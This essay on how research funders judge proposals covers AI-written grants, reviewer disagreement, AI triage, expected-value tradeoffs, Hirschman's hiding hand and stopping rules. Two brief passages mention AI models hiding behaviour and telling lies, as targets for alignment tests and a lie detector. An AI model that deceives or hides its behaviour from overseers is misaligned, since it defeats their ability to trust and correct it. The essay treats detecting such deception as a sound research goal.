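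AI has made polished plans much easier to write. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) used word patterns in the abstracts of US grant proposals to estimate how much of each proposal AI had written or revised. They studied confidential proposals from two large universities as well as public awards. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use. Funded projects with high AI use produced about 5 percent more papers in their first year or two, but no significant increase in highly cited papers. At the National Science Foundation, AI use had no significant link with funding or output.

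At both agencies, proposals with more AI text were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's proposals with that researcher's other proposals, so differences in ability between researchers can't explain the pattern. But the study doesn't establish cause, since researchers may use AI more on safer projects. The pattern is still a warning that AI may improve an application's chances of funding more than it improves the research.

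Reviewers also disagree about what a good application is. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026), a study of 2,267 UK applications, found an average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers of the same application and 0.38 between members of the final panels. These scores cover more than how well a plan is defined, and reviewers would probably agree more if they used a standard checklist. But with correlations this low, a strict cutoff would reject many applications that a different reviewer would have passed.

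UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, is changing how it assesses applications, partly because of AI (UKRI, 2026). It plans to interview applicants for some higher-risk awards, which could help show whether they understand their own plans. It will also test AI assessment on past applications and compare the results with the human decisions. That test can show whether AI agrees with earlier panels, but not whether either can pick research that works.

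Other funders have moved faster. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI eliminated half the applications in a cybersecurity research competition before any person read them. After a backlash, the organizer, CRANE, agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). If CRANE publishes the results, they will provide a rare estimate of how often such a filter rejects applications that human reviewers would fund.

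### Important work that is hard to define

Even an accurate score for how well a plan is defined could direct funding to the wrong problems. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve speakers of a small language, for which no dataset or agreed measure of success exists. A rival proposes to study a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably prefer the rival, but if every panel does so, the lack of earlier research will keep the small language poorly studied.

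Early rejections can also have lasting effects. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of Dutch researchers whose funding applications had scored just above or just below the cutoff. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often.

In alignment research, too, tests for recognizable cheating are much easier to specify than methods for detecting behavior that a model hides. A funder who insisted on a clear deliverable would mostly support the tests, whether or not they addressed the larger danger.

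A filter can also screen out rare, very large successes. Consider two agendas that each cost $3 million.

| | Well-defined agenda | Poorly defined agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 5% |
| Value if it succeeds | $10 million | $400 million |
| Expected value | $6 million | $20 million |
| Expected gain after costs | $3 million | $17 million |

A funder who selects for definition, or simply for the chance of success, will choose the first agenda and give up $14 million in expected gain. The second agenda has the higher expected gain as long as its chance of success is above 1.5 percent. But it has a 95 percent chance of failing, and a funder who backs ten independent agendas like it still has a 60 percent chance of seeing them all fail.

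The example also depends heavily on the $400 million estimate, which the agenda's supporters may have exaggerated. If success were worth $100 million, the vaguer agenda's expected value would be $5 million, less than that of the well-defined one. A possible large payoff is a reason to consider more than how well a plan is defined, but it doesn't justify funding every vague proposal with an ambitious goal.

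### Hirschman's hiding hand

In *The principle of the hiding hand*, the economist Hirschman (1967) argued that some good projects begin only because nobody sees how hard they will be. His main example was a mill in Karnaphuli, now in Bangladesh, that opened in 1953 and made paper mostly from local bamboo. The bamboo, which flowers only once every 50 to 70 years, flowered and died. The mill then imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages across the region, and began research on faster-growing plants.

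Hirschman argued that people underestimate their ability to solve problems, so if they saw a project's difficulties clearly, they would turn down projects they could complete. Because they also underestimate the difficulties, they start these projects anyway, and by the time the trouble appears they have invested too much to give up easily. On this view, very thorough early definition could stop good projects by revealing their problems too soon.

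In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. If Hirschman was right about typical projects, benefits should exceed their estimates by more than costs do. Flyvbjerg measured costs by construction cost and benefits, in most cases, by first-year figures such as traffic or power generation.

| | Average actual cost / estimate | Average actual benefit / estimate |
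|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| All eight project types | 1.39 | 0.90 |

The average project cost 39 percent more than planned and delivered 10 percent less benefit. Hirschman's pattern was absent in 80 percent of projects, a figure that presumably comes from the 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg found that the gains from the 20 percent that fit the pattern did not make up for the losses on the rest.

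Hirschman had studied only 11 projects, and he later admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasize unexpected successes. The paper mill lost money throughout the 1970s.

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that Flyvbjerg had ignored projects' unintended effects and their lifetime costs and benefits. In Ika's sample of 161 World Bank projects, the hiding hand was more common than its opposite. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that Ika had relied on supervisors' memories of how well projects had gone. Ika also counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success, so random answers would have made 57 percent of projects look successful. By Flyvbjerg's account, Ika found the opposite pattern in 3 percent of projects and the hiding hand four times as often, or in about 12 percent, so even Ika's data wouldn't make the hiding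 hand typical.

Flyvbjerg's evidence is much stronger, and a good reason not to start a railway in the hope that someone will rescue it. It is weaker evidence about research, partly because the test, like IPA's definition of success, compares results with promises. A project expected to return $300 million on a cost of $100 million would, with average errors, return $270 million on $139 million and still be well worth doing. A research result can also be worth a hundred times what anyone expected, while a road's capacity limits how far its traffic can exceed the forecast.

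Funders can support such research without hiding its difficulty. They can accept that an agenda has a 5 percent chance of success and still pay for a first step. Hirschman regarded the hiding hand as a crutch and hoped that planners would learn to do without it.

### A defined next test

The best argument for requiring some definition is that vague agendas are hard to correct or stop. If nobody has said what a bad result would look like, researchers can explain away almost any result. Projects tend to continue even when failure is fairly visible. Flyvbjerg cites an estimate that owners abandon only 9 percent of IT projects, although IT projects are among the easiest to abandon and among the worst performers.

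A long plan doesn't solve this problem. Hirschman describes a program to improve livestock farming in Uruguay that covered fences, fertilizer, irrigation, animal disease, transport, prices and much else. Nobody could carry out all of it, so the experts could always blame a failure on whatever the farmers and officials had left undone. Hirschman thought experts who knew the remedy would have proposed a much narrower program.

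Funders can avoid this by asking for a defined next test and a stopping rule, even when researchers can't define the end product. For example, nobody can yet specify a reliable lie detector for advanced AI models. But a team hoping to build one could agree to train a detector on one model and, within a year, test whether it catches at least 80 percent of planted lies in another, with false alarms on no more than 5 percent of honest answers. If it falls short, the team would drop that kind of detector.

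Suppose the agenda costs $1 million a year for five years and has a 5 percent chance of success. A workable method would pass the first-year test 90 percent of the time, and an unworkable one 20 percent of the time.

| | Fund all five years | Stop if the first-year test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending | $5 million | $1.9 million |
| Chance of eventual success | 5% | 4.5% |
| Expected spending per success | $100 million | $43 million |

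The stopping rule loses a tenth of the successes but saves more than 60 percent of the money, which the funder can spend on other agendas. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises the chance of success from 5 to 19 percent. This ratio comes from a test of the method itself rather than being borrowed from oil and gas.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the benefit shrinks as the test gets easier. If a method that doesn't work would pass 80 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 and spending per success falls only to about $94 million. Researchers have a reason to propose tests they expect to pass, so someone outside the team should ask how often a method that doesn't work would pass.

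Stopping rules can also end good work too early. Hirschman contrasts two colonial projects in East Africa that ran into financial trouble. The government abandoned a groundnut scheme within a few years, while a hydroelectric station at Owen Falls survived long enough to find new customers. For projects whose problems show up early, he advised gradual pilots run by an agency with a long-term commitment. A research funder could similarly apply the stopping rule to the method and keep supporting the researchers while they try another one.

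Some important questions are still too vague for any useful test. For these, Trattner and LaRosa propose limited preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve. The researcher studying the small language could spend a year finding out whether a usable dataset is possible, and a clear "no" would be a legitimate result. For conceptual work in alignment, a funder could set a budget and a deadline, then ask whether the researchers can describe an experiment or a proof that would show they were wrong.
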